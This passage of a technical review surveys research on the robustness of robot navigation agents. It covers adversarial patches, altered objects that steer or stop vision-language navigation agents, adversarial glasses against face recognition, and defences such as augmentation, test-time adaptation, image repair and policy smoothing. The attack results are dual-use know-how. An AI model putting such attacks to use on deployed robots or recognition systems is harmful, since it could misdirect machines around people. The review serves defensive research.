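| Average | 94.85% | 72.46% | 0.52 | 0.31 |

On average, SR fell by 24% and SPL by 40% relative to the clean scores. Many agents evidently still found the object but searched longer. The patch on the bed, for example, lowered SPL without causing more failures.

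The figures for single objects are uncertain. Chen and colleagues used one scene for each kind of object and report 100 test episodes, but 100 episodes cannot produce a success rate of 93.75%. That rate is consistent with 15 successes in 16 episodes, and the results for the bed, sofa and toilet are also consistent with 14 to 17 episodes each. The patch on the plant may therefore have caused only five more failures.

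In the television results, the detector's failure rate on single views was a poor guide to the agent's success over a whole episode. With the patch, the detector missed the television in 98.35% of sampled views, yet the agent still succeeded in 60% of episodes. The agent may need to detect the television only once. If the detector had a 1.65% chance of finding it in each view, independently of the others, the chance of at least one detection would reach 60% after about 55 views. However, real views are correlated, and the agent may have approached from angles outside the sample. An earlier method that altered the object's whole surface made the detector miss the television in 85% of views but caused no episodes to fail.

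Yang, Shi and colleagues tried to control where the VLN agent HAMT went by altering a large object on its route, such as a sofa or cabinet. The altered object had to work with instructions and routes not used to design it, whereas *AdvNav* searched for a new pattern for each instruction. Using routes from R2R and RxR, they moved the agent along the correct route to the object, then let it continue by itself.

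| Result | R2R, unaltered | R2R, altered | RxR, unaltered | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack meant to stop the agent: stops at the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Attack meant to redirect it: reaches its own goal | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |
| Attack meant to redirect it: stops at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |

Disrupting the agent was much easier than steering it to a chosen place. In RxR, the agent passed near the attacker's destination in 79% of cases but stopped there in only 20%. Yang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from RxR's long routes not to stop early, which would also explain why the stopping attack was weaker there.

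They also provide evidence that attacks on navigation work better when they take several steps into account. In a smaller test on R2R, objects optimised for a single viewpoint led the agent to the attacker's destination in 4% of cases, compared with 19% for objects optimised for three successive viewpoints. The object may be out of sight for part of the redirected route, so it has to influence later decisions through what the agent remembers or where the agent has already gone.

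The conditions favoured the attacker. Each object filled at least 40% of one of the images in the agent's panorama, and objects that took up more of the view had a stronger effect. The attacker also needed a 3D model of the building and full access to the agent's network.

All three studies used simulations. Evidence from real robots comes mainly from robot arms. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) both found that physical attacks lowered the arms' success rates. Some of these experiments provide little evidence about changing viewpoints, because the real arm in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had only one fixed camera. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) did test moving cameras and found that altered 3D objects were more effective than flat patches.

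### Physical disguises in face recognition

Someone wearing printed glasses to deceive a border gate has an easier task. The camera is fixed, and travellers must face it from a standard distance. Face alignment then puts the glasses at nearly the same pixels each time, so they behave almost like a pattern fixed to the camera. Lu and colleagues pointed out that an early study of such glasses used a single close-up photograph for each image.

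A person avoiding a surveillance camera is seen from more varied distances and angles, but can look down or turn away. In both cases the wearer has some control over the view, whereas the maker of an altered sofa has none because the robot's movements determine the viewpoint.

### Movement as a defence

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, used movement to protect recognition systems. After each look, a perception network combines the new image oₜ with its belief bₜ₋₁, a summary of what it has seen so far. It then outputs an answer and an updated belief, which a second network uses to choose the next camera movement. In theory, the best choice under their training objective is the view that most reduces uncertainty about the correct answer y:

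H(y | bₜ₋₁) − H(y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system considers two people equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A view that makes one of them 90% likely lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. An altered object could also make the system confident in a wrong answer, so training penalises errors rather than uncertainty alone.

The defence was tested on simulated 3D faces wearing altered glasses, with 100 pairs of people and at most four looks. The table gives attack success rates for some of the tests. PatchZero is a defence that tries to find and erase a patch in a single image. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account.

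| Aim and attack | No defence | PatchZero | Embodied Active Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a match, standard attack | 100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Avoid a match, designed for many views | 98.0% | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| Avoid a match, adaptive | 100% | 88.9% | 22.1% |
| Impersonate, standard attack | 100% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Impersonate, designed for many views | 89.0% | 45.8% | 7.2% |
| Impersonate, adaptive | 100% | 89.8% | 8.3% |

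Wu and colleagues report that their defence reduced attack success by 95% on average. This matches the face results for four attack methods not used in training, where average success fell from 98% to 4%. The average excludes adaptive attacks, which reduced the improvement to 78% when the attacker aimed to avoid a match. The adaptive results may still understate the danger, because an exact attack on the whole sequence of views would have taken too much computer memory, so Wu and colleagues optimised the glasses for random camera movements instead.

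The defence was less effective in object detection. In a driving simulator with patches on billboards, attacks lowered the detector's average precision from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. The defence raised it to just over 39%, recovering about half the loss.

An experiment with random camera movements produced evidence for both sides of the 2017 dispute. Combining several random views of a face reduced the success rate of a standard impersonation attack to 4%, but glasses designed to work from many views still succeeded 77% of the time. Using the recurrent belief instead lowered this to 31%, learning where to look lowered it to 11%, and training with patches of random noise lowered it to 7%. Movement alone is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who has planned for it, and most of the protection comes from choosing and combining views well.

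The first version chose each view for its immediate benefit and often went back to views it had already seen. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a new version by trial and error to plan further ahead. It takes up to 16 looks, and its reward for each one is

rₜ = L(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − γ L(ŷₜ, y),

where L is the error of the current answer ŷ. Apart from the discount γ, the reward is positive when the latest look has made the answer better.

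The worst attack tested avoided a match 14.43% of the time, compared with 22.11% for the first version. For impersonation, the figures were 7.37% and 9.38%. With only about 100 pairs, these differences could be due to chance. The two versions did equally well against glasses designed for many views, so allowing four times as many looks seems to have helped little against them.

### Whether a navigation agent can afford extra looks

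Neither version had a destination to reach, so only the limit on looks restricted looking around. A navigation agent may have to spend time or leave its route to look around. In the reward that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, each action subtracts 0.01 and success adds 10. Turning 30 degrees to the side and back, in steps of 10 degrees, takes six actions and subtracts 0.06. This is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points.

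However, turning on the spot hardly changes the distance or angle from which the agent sees an object. In the face simulator, the camera swung around the face, and a robot would have to walk to get a similar change of view. On an 8-metre route, walking one metre to the side and back lowers the SPL of a perfect episode from 1 to 0.8. The detour also takes at least eight forward steps of 25 centimetres, while an average VLN route in continuous space has about 56 actions. Such a detour would therefore be practical once or twice per route, but not at every step.

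An agent would benefit most from an extra look just before a decision it can't reverse, especially stopping. In Yang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, the altered object often made HAMT stop at once, so a defence that waited for signs of trouble would have acted too late. An agent also gets new views as it walks towards an object, and it could combine these in a recurrent belief without leaving its route. However, the experiments on VLN memory suggest that images from a wrong turn could then make recovery harder.

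### Harmless changes of viewpoint

Changing the camera's position on the robot can also disturb an agent, without any attacker. Raising the camera from the poster example by 60 centimetres shifts an object one metre away by about 77 pixels in the image, and an object five metres away by about 15. The correct route stays the same. No fixed pattern added to the image could reproduce this change.

Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, varied the camera's height and vertical angle from episode to episode. They then gave existing VLN agents extra training with two parts. One part uses pairs of images taken from the same place in the same direction, but with different camera positions. It trains the agent to represent both images in a similar way, by minimising

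−log [ exp(u⁺) / ( exp(u⁺) + Σ exp(u⁻) ) ],

where u⁺ is the similarity between the two images' representations and each u⁻ is the similarity to an image of another place or the opposite direction. The loss is small when the matching pair is much more similar than the others. In the other part, a frozen copy of the network that proposes waypoints sees the normal view, and a second copy learns to propose the same waypoints from the shifted view.

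The table gives success rates with varied camera positions, before and after this training.

| Agent and routes | Buildings used in training | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| ETPNav, R2R-CE | 49% → 64% | 47% → 55% |
| ETPNav, RxR-CE | 40% → 55% | 39% → 50% |
| BEVBert, R2R-CE | 57% → 63% | 49% → 52% |

The gains were smaller in new buildings, so part of what the agents learned seems to apply only to buildings they had already seen. Sun and colleagues report that the training often improved performance with the normal camera position too. They also ran a small test on a real robot in two places.

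The training raised ETPNav's success rate in new buildings from 52% to 57% when the camera was fixed near the ground. GVNav, an agent trained specifically for this camera height, succeeded in 55% of episodes. BEVBert succeeded in 59% with or without the extra training.

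## Methods for making agents robust, and which carry over from static tasks

Training agents on shifted camera positions is a form of data augmentation, a common way to make vision systems more robust. For a classifier, a developer alters each training photograph, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and keeps the label. This works only if the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. That is harder to ensure in navigation, where a shifted image can look like the start of a turn.

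Augmentation can also let an agent practice returning to its route after a wrong turn, which a classifier doesn't need to do. As with DAgger, the agent gets this practice only if it controls its own movements during training.

### Training on altered images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a PointNav agent with random crops, shifts and colour changes, none of which was among their test corruptions. The table gives success rates for agents with a colour camera.

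| Corruption | Ordinary training | With augmentation | Further training on site, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | |
| Narrow field of view | 42.5% | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 81.3% | 97.2% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 88.4% | 96.5% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 23.9% | 91.8% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the best possible result. It comes from training the ordinary agent for about 166,000 more steps in the corrupted test flats, with the usual rewards. The agent may have learned the layout of the flats as well as how to cope with the corruption.

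With the narrow field of view, augmentation did almost as well as this extra training, probably because a cropped image resembles a narrow view. It helped only a little with blur and the cracked lens, and it reduced performance under spatter. As with classifiers, augmentation seems to work best when it resembles the corruption the system later encounters.

In navigation, the developer must also decide how long each alteration should last. Jiang and colleagues trained ETPNav, the VLN agent that chooses its waypoints from depth images, with either a new corruption drawn for every frame or the same kind of corruption for a whole episode. They also tried distillation and adapters. The table gives percentage success rates on R2R routes, and retention scores relative to a clean success rate of 65%.

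| Corruption | New corruption per frame | Same corruption per episode | Distillation | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 52 | 66 | 62 | 16 |
| Defocus blur | 51 | 60 | 59 | 14 |
| Black-out | 58 | 52 | 61 | 26 |
| Average of five other colour corruptions | 60 | 60 | 60 | 23 |
| **Retention, colour** | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Random depth noise | 33 | 59 | 42 | 55 |
| Missing depth readings | 51 | 25 | 66 | 54 |
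| Multipath | 31 | 43 | 61 | 62 |
| Depth quantization | 59 | 61 | 52 | 60 |
| **Retention, depth** | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of per-episode corruption to temporal coherence. ETPNav builds a map as it moves, and they argue that steady corruption lets it update the map consistently, while noise that changes from frame to frame disrupts its choice of waypoints.

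The individual results only partly support this. On colour images, the whole advantage comes from the two kinds of blur. On depth images, per-episode training raised success by 26 percentage points under random noise and lowered it by 26 when readings were missing. Temporal coherence does not explain why success with missing readings fell by half.

Two more per-episode versions help show which differences are stable. One drew the most harmful corruptions more often, and the other used stronger corruptions. Success stayed between 60% and 66% under both kinds of blur and between 25% and 32% with missing readings, so the advantage on blur and the disadvantage on missing readings both seem real. But success under random depth noise fell from 59% to 38% and 42% in the two new versions, which suggests that much of the 26-point gain was luck or depended on details of the training.

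Another, simpler explanation for the blur results is that per-episode training resembled the tests more closely, because the tests kept one kind of corruption for the whole episode. Testing both agents with a corruption that changes at every frame could separate the two explanations. The per-episode agent should still perform better if coherent training is better in general, whereas the per-frame agent should perform better if the advantage comes from similarity to the test.

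Distillation trains one network, the student, to match another, the teacher. Here the teacher had already trained on corrupted images, and the student learned to match the teacher's action probabilities and internal features while also receiving corrupted images. This made little difference on colour images but raised depth retention to 0.85, compared with 0.62 for ETPNav without a remedy.

Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a network whose other weights stay fixed. They gave the best retention on depth images and by far the worst on colour images. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor colour results to an incompatibility with the colour encoder, the part of the network that turns colour images into features. The colour adapters may have done harm, since under black-outs ETPNav lost 15% of its success on RxR without a remedy, but 60% on R2R with adapters. An obvious next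 step is to combine adapters for depth with augmentation for colour, but Jiang and colleagues do not report testing this.

In single runs on the real robot, augmentation shortened ETPNav's route from 50 to 42 steps in noisy low light and from 52 to 46 with black-outs. The clean route took 25 steps, so most of the detour remained.

### Adapting on site

Augmentation depends on guessing the corruption in advance, whereas test-time adaptation adjusts the network during use, without labels. *Test-Time Adaptation of 3D Point Clouds via Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) lists several such methods first proposed for images. Some make the network's outputs more confident, some correct the statistics of its internal features, and some train it on a side task such as predicting an image's rotation.

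When an agent adapts, unlike a classifier, it also changes which images it adapts to afterwards.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested two side tasks. In action prediction, the network receives two successive images and predicts the action the agent took between them. In rotation prediction, it receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle. The agent first learned the side task together with navigation, on clean images. It then trained on the side task alone for about 166,000 steps in the corrupted flats, because it received no rewards there. The idea is that visual features that solve the side task despite the corruption will also help with navigation.

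| Corruption | Ordinary agent | Action prediction, before → after adapting | Rotation prediction, before → after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% → 37.3% | 98.7% → 94.6% |
| Narrow field of view | 42.5% | 45.7% → 32.9% | 45.0% → 50.6% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 83.4% → 41.0% | 32.2% → 79.2% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 72.7% → 57.9% | 67.1% → 60.4% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 20.4% → 14.2% | 23.5% → 61.1% |

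Under defocus blur, rotation prediction improved on the ordinary agent by 3 percentage points. Its gain seems much larger, but most of it only repaired damage caused by learning this side task. Adaptation brought a large improvement over the ordinary agent only under spatter, and it made the agent much worse with a cracked lens.

Adapting by action prediction lowered success in every condition. It reduced clean success from 98.45% to 37.31%, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't explain. Clean inputs have no corruption to adapt to, so the updates themselves must have caused the drop. But rotation prediction used the same number of steps and lowered success by only 4 points, so a long series of updates doesn't always cause such a large drop.

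One possible cause is that action prediction uses the agent's own actions as labels. Suppose an early update makes the agent turn left more often. Its new training data then contain mostly left turns, so the network can predict "left" and usually be right without using much of the image. Its visual features may deteriorate, which would worsen its navigation and skew its data further. In rotation prediction, by contrast, the four angles can stay equally common whatever the agent does.

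Training both side tasks on the same recorded frames would test this explanation, because it would remove the feedback. If action prediction still badly hurt the agent's performance, the task itself would be the cause. The adapted agent also did better with a cracked lens than with clean images, which suggests that the results of this kind of adaptation are unstable.

Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through Uncertainty*, saw a similar collapse in other methods that adjust weights by gradient steps. The agents stopped working when updates accumulated over many episodes, so the researchers restored the original weights at the start of each episode. The 166,000 steps in the earlier experiment also cover many episodes, at least 550. Restoring the weights prevents a lasting collapse, but the agent must adapt again in every episode. *Turning Adaptation into Assets* (2026)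 similarly criticises existing methods for navigation for treating each adaptation as an isolated task and accumulating no reusable knowledge.

### Correcting the statistics of each image

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' own method, first called TTA-Nav and now FEP-Nav, needs no gradient steps. It changes only the normalisation layers of the visual encoder. Such a layer rescales each feature value z by

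z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are constants learned in training. Normally μ and σ also stay fixed after training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and dim light halves all its values. A value of 3 becomes 1.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the fixed statistics turn this into −0.5 instead of the correct 1. The dim image has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and with these statistics the result is (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, as it should be.

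The table compares FEP-Nav with two methods from image classification, TENT and DUA, on 994 PointNav episodes in 14 unfamiliar buildings. TENT adjusts the network to concentrate its action probabilities on fewer actions. DUA updates μ and σ as running averages over successive frames, while the best version of FEP-Nav computes them from the current frame alone.

| Corruption | No adaptation | TENT | DUA | FEP-Nav |
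|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 23% | 49% | 83% | 89% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Low light | 70% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Spatter | 71% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Defocus blur | 75% | 86% | 92% | 83% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| Random colour changes | 81% | 90% | 81% | 95% |
| Half of frames dark, at random | 91% | 92% | 76% | 97% |

All three methods helped in most conditions, so methods designed for classifiers can work on agents. How well they work depends partly on how persistent the corruption is. Running averages worked well in constant low light. But when half the frames turned dark at random, DUA, which uses running averages, lowered success from 91% to 76% because its averages mixed dark and bright frames and fitted neither. Using only the current frame avoids this problem.

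The original *DD-PPO* agent also needs methods to make it robust. It succeeded in 98% of clean episodes, but in 4% of episodes with rain and 48% of episodes with speckle noise.

FEP-Nav's second component is a decoder that reconstructs a clean-looking image from the corrected features, and the agent navigates using that image. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained the decoder on 112,000 clean frames, so it needs no examples of corruption. They report average success of 89% with normalisation alone and 92% with both components, with clean images included in the averages.

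But the version with normalisation alone has the same scores as DUA, which suggests that it used running averages. If so, the full method differs from it by adding the decoder and using single-frame statistics. A version with the decoder and running averages scored only 85%, so the advantage may come mostly from the single-frame statistics. Testing those statistics without the decoder would settle this.

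The full FEP-Nav method adds 0.045 seconds per frame on a small computer designed for robots. In a physical test, a drone had to fly around a suitcase without hitting it. With dirt on the camera, it succeeded in 27% of 30 attempts without adaptation, 30% with DUA and 80% with FEP-Nav.

Test-time adaptation may improve an agent's predictions more than its safety. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested adaptation on six driving models in severe fog. On average, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the lost accuracy in planned paths but only 23.3% of the lost safety, as measured by collisions.

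### Learning to ignore noise before learning to navigate

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, trained the visual encoder separately, on 60,000 single images from the training flats. They added random noise to each image, hid three quarters of it and trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the clean original. A second term in the training objective made the encoder's features for the noisy and clean versions of an image more alike:

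L = L_reconstruction + 0.1 · L_difference.

RDMAE-Nav is a PointNav agent trained on features from a frozen encoder. The decoder was discarded before this training, and the agent does not repair images while navigating.

| Corruption | Ordinary agent | RDMAE-Nav | Same encoder without noise in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 89.3% | 8.6% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 81.3% | 10.1% |
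| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 92.8% | 67.4% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 83.1% | 49.0% |
| Narrow field of view | 42.5% | 54.4% | 31.6% |

The ordinary agent uses a different, smaller encoder, so the first two columns alone can't show whether denoising improved robustness. The last column shows that it did, because the new encoder was much less robust without denoising.

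Pretraining on single images can therefore carry over well to an agent. The gains follow a pattern similar to those from augmentation. Peng and colleagues suggest that performance under spatter and speckle noise improved so much because these corruptions are close to the random noise used in training. With a narrow field of view, the agent succeeded less often than the one trained on random crops (54.4% against 71.7%). The method also lowered success on clean images by almost 5 percentage points.

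### Repairing images during navigation

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and repairs each image before the agent sees it. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues compared FEP-Nav with MPRNet, a restoration network that learns from pairs of clean and damaged images. MPRNet was better for blur, raising success to 92% with defocus blur and 96% with motion blur. With MPRNet in rain, the agent succeeded in only 24% of episodes, about the same as without repair. The researchers suggest that the simulated rain differed statistically from the rain in MPRNet's training data, even if the two look alike to a person.

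A repaired image can also be worse for navigation than the damaged one. Zhang and Chen tested several repair methods on the VLN agent NaVid. On RxR-CE routes with JPEG compression, NaVid succeeded in 34.2% of episodes without repair, 30.9% with the denoising network SCUNet, and 25.0% and 31.5% with two versions of a method that generates a new image from the damaged one. These methods repair each frame separately, so the same wall can look different from one frame to the next.

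Zhang and Chen's own method, FlowDec, uses earlier frames to avoid this. It works on a compressed representation of the image and learns to turn random noise z₀ into the representation z₁ of a clean image. Training uses points on the straight line between them,

zₜ = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀,

where t runs from 0 to 1. A network learns to predict the direction from z₀ to z₁, given the damaged image. During navigation, FlowDec starts from a mixture of 95% noise and 5% damaged image and follows the predicted direction in 20 small steps. It then checks the result against the previous frame:

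1. It subtracts the new representation from the previous one.
2. It compares this difference with the typical difference for the agent's last action, such as a 15-degree left turn. The typical differences come from 2.4 million pairs of clean frames.
3. If the distance w from the typical difference is above 0.25, it repairs the image again, this time using the previous frame and action as well.
4. If the second result has a smaller distance w′, it mixes the two, giving the second a weight of w / (w + w′).

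With w = 0.4 and w′ = 0.2, for example, the second result gets two thirds of the weight. FlowDec uses the previous frame only some of the time because that frame is itself a repaired image, and an error in it could spread from one repair to the next even if the agent moved correctly.

Averaged over the six most harmful corruptions, FlowDec raised NaVid's success rate from 21.6% to about 27.0% on R2R-CE and from 30.7% to about 33.6% on RxR-CE, relative gains of 25% and 9%. The success rates on clean images were 41.4% and 45.7%, so FlowDec recovered about 28% and 19% of the success lost to corruption. It lowered success on clean images by half a percentage point or less.

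Zhang and Chen attribute these gains to consistency between frames, which they consider more important than the quality of each repaired image. They measured consistency by how far successive frames depart from the expected motion. Under JPEG compression and low contrast, SCUNet was slightly more consistent than FlowDec, but NaVid performed worse with SCUNet than with FlowDec. On R2R-CE with low contrast, NaVid never reached the goal when using SCUNet. Consistency is therefore not sufficient for these gains, though it may be necessary.

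FlowDec adds about 0.17 seconds to each step on a powerful graphics card. NaVid alone takes 0.37 seconds per step, so FlowDec increases the time by almost half, adding about 12 seconds over a 70-step route. The two generative methods add 0.59 and 1.41 seconds per step. Slow repair is usually acceptable for a classifier, but it may force a moving robot to stop or act on an old image.

On the four-legged robot, FlowDec raised the number of successes from 14 to 25 in 80 trials. It helped on all four tasks.

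### Adversarial training

None of these tests involved an attacker who knows the defence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) names two promising defences against attacks on single images: adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the error under the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

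min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, the developer attacks the network on each training image and then trains it to give the correct label y anyway.

An agent has no fixed set of images and often no single correct action, so robust training aims for the policy with the highest total reward under the worst perturbation. The attack used in training should therefore target reward over whole episodes. An attack that targets only the next action needs less computation but may provide little useful practice, since one did almost no harm in Walker2d.

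*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes earlier work that alternates between training the policy and training a learned adversary. The attack grows stronger as the agent improves, but this training gives no guarantee against attacks the adversary did not find.

### Randomised smoothing for one image

Randomised smoothing provides such a guarantee for a classifier. It adds different random noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the image, classifies them and outputs the most frequent class. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies this to a model that answers questions about medical images.

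The guarantee works because noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If the classifier gives a class to noisy copies of the original image with probability p, it must give the same class to noisy copies of the perturbed image with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class stays the most frequent as long as this is above one half, so the answer can't change for any perturbation smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

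For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, with colour values from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.32. An attacker could use all of it to change one colour value by 82 levels on the 0–255 scale, or spread it evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image and change each value by less than a fifth of a level.

### Policy smoothing for a whole episode

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to agents. At each step, the agent adds new random noise to its observation and acts on the result. It needs only one noisy copy per step, so the method adds almost no computation during use. The attacker has a budget B for the entire episode,

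√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B,

and may spend it evenly or save it for a decisive moment.

The classifier's guarantee does not apply directly to an episode, even if all its observations are treated as a single long input. The proof requires the attacker to choose the perturbation without knowing the noise, but the agent's actions can reveal the noise during an episode. Suppose the noise in the first image makes a robot pass a pillar on the left instead of the right, and the attacker perturbs the second image only if the robot went left. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise, so the perturbed observations no longer follow the shifted normal distribution that the proof requires.

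Kumar and colleagues therefore proved a new result for attackers who react. They showed that the guarantee against such an attacker is no weaker than against one who spends the whole budget on a single value in the first observation. That attacker has no noise to react to, so the familiar formula applies again. If the smoothed agent reaches a certain total reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, it does so under any attack within the budget with probability at least

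Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B / σ).

With p = 0.95, the probability stays at or above 74% under an attack with B = σ, and at or above 36% with B = 2σ. Unlike some other guarantees, this one doesn't require every action to stay the same. It also doesn't require the Markov property or full knowledge of the state, so it can cover agents with memory.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including the video games Pong and Freeway, played from 84 × 84 pixel images. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong lasting about 100 steps, the reward guaranteed under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under one practical attack. Smoothed agents earned more under attack than the guaranteed reward, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too cautious or their attack too weak.

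The guarantees did not scale to the length of a full game of Pong. Long navigation routes pose a similar problem, because a fixed pattern uses some of the budget in every frame. A pattern that changes each value of a 256 × 256 colour image by half a brightness level has a norm of 0.87 on the 0–1 scale, and over 100 frames it uses a budget of 8.7. If p is 0.95, guaranteeing even 50% success would require noise with σ = 5.3, which would obscure the image. Policy smoothing therefore can't give a useful guarantee against the universal pattern of Ying and colleagues, even on the smaller reading of its size.

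The bound also applies only to averages. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes it differently, describes it as a lower limit on the expected total reward over a limited number of steps. It does not guarantee that any particular episode will succeed, or that the robot won't hit a person on the way, unless the reward counts such a collision as failure. The probability p is estimated from sample episodes, so a guarantee measured in one set of buildings may not hold in others. Mud on the lens or an altered sofa can easily exceed the perturbation budget.

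The guarantee from randomised smoothing applies only to the agent with noise added to its observations, which may perform much worse than the original agent. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained agents with both adversarial perturbations and smoothing. Applying the classifier version of randomised smoothing to the trained agents lowered their clean success rate to about 65%. The paper therefore recommends using the agents without this step, so the guarantee does not cover them.

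## How much research on navigation robustness exists

Researchers who test the robustness of navigation agents often describe the subject as neglected. In 2022, Ying and colleagues wrote that it had received "little attention", and in 2024 Chen and colleagues called research on attacks "scarce". In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues disrupted VLN agents by changing the room lighting and called the agents' robustness "insufficiently studied". In May 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that researchers often treated visual robustness in VLN as "anecdotal observations". A month later, Zhang and Chen wrote that nobody had systematically studied image corruption in continuous VLN.

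The statements from 2022 and 2024 seem fair, since Chen and colleagues could point to only a few earlier attacks on navigation agents. The statement from June 2026 was out of date, because three months earlier Jiang and colleagues had tested three agents in continuous VLN under eight corruptions of the colour image. One of them was NaVid, the only agent Zhang and Chen tested. Zhang and Chen cite neither this work nor the 2021 study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. They may have finished their experiments before the March paper appeared, but the 2021 study had been out for five years.

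Several recent works also claim to be the first of their kind. One of them, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), surveys robots and other embodied systems in general and describes their safety as "still in its infancy".

| Date | Work | Claimed first |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | *Safety of Embodied Navigation* | Comprehensive study of the safety of embodied navigation |
| March 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | Benchmark combining varied colour and depth corruptions with changed instructions |
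| May 2026 | *Safety in Embodied AI* | Systematic and comprehensive treatment of safety in embodied AI |
| June 2026 | Zhang and Chen | Work on repairing corrupted images for continuous VLN |

These claims are compatible because each covers a different combination of topics. Zhang and Chen may well have been the first to repair images for continuous VLN, even though others had already measured how much corrupted images reduce navigation performance. But such a narrow claim is weak evidence that navigation robustness as a whole is unstudied.

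### A count of the studies

The table of representative attacks in *Safety of Embodied Navigation* is a poor measure of how much research exists on navigation robustness. It lists 16 papers, but only three, by Ying et al., Chen et al. and Yang et al., are among the navigation experiments described earlier. According to the survey, two others, which use lasers and electromagnetic signals, also affect navigation. Most of the rest either attack other systems, for example with clothing that hides people from detectors, or manipulate a language model through its prompts or training. The survey also omits the 2021 study of ordinary corruption.

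The table below lists 17 studies that compare navigation with and without perturbed images. It leaves out self-driving cars, robot arms and disturbances that affect only a robot's movements. Agents with different sensors or language models count separately, but versions of one agent with different remedies count once. A dash means no confirmed robot test or code release.

| Date | Study | Task | Perturbation | Agents | Real robot | Public code |
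|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Liu, Huang and colleagues | Question answering | Altered objects | 2 or more | – | – |
| 2021 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | PointNav, ObjectNav | 7 corruptions | 4 | – | Yes |
| 2022 | Ying and colleagues | PointNav | Universal pattern | 2 | – | – |
| 2022 | Rajič | PointNav | Corruptions with noisy movement | 2 | – | – |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | PointNav | Corruptions | 2 | – | – |
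| 2024 | Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues | PointNav | Corruptions | 2 | Drone | – |
| 2024 | Chen and colleagues | ObjectNav | Patch on the goal | 1 | – | Yes |
| 2024 | Yang, Shi and colleagues | VLN | Altered objects | 1 | – | – |
| 2025 | Kang, Perincherry and colleagues | VLN | 5 corruptions | 1 | – | – |
| 2025 | Sun, Weng and colleagues | VLN | Camera height and angle | 3 | Yes | – |
| 2025 | Li and colleagues | VLN | Room lighting | 2 | – | – |
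| March 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | VLN, ObjectNav | 8 colour and 4 depth corruptions | 7 | Wheeled | Promised |
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues | VLN | Light, blur, camera position | 3 | – | – |
| June 2026 | Zhang and Chen | VLN | 12 corruptions | 1 | Four-legged | Yes |
| July 2026 | Li and Jiang | VLN | Optimised haze | 3 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | PointNav, ObjectNav | 7 corruptions | 2 | – | – |
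| September 2026 | Makowski and colleagues | VLN | Blurred memory | 3 or more | – | – |

Six of the 17 studies date from 2026, which suggests that research is growing, but the list is probably incomplete and recent work may be easier to find. There are also fewer independent groups than papers. For example, Changhao Chen co-authored both the June and the July 2026 studies.

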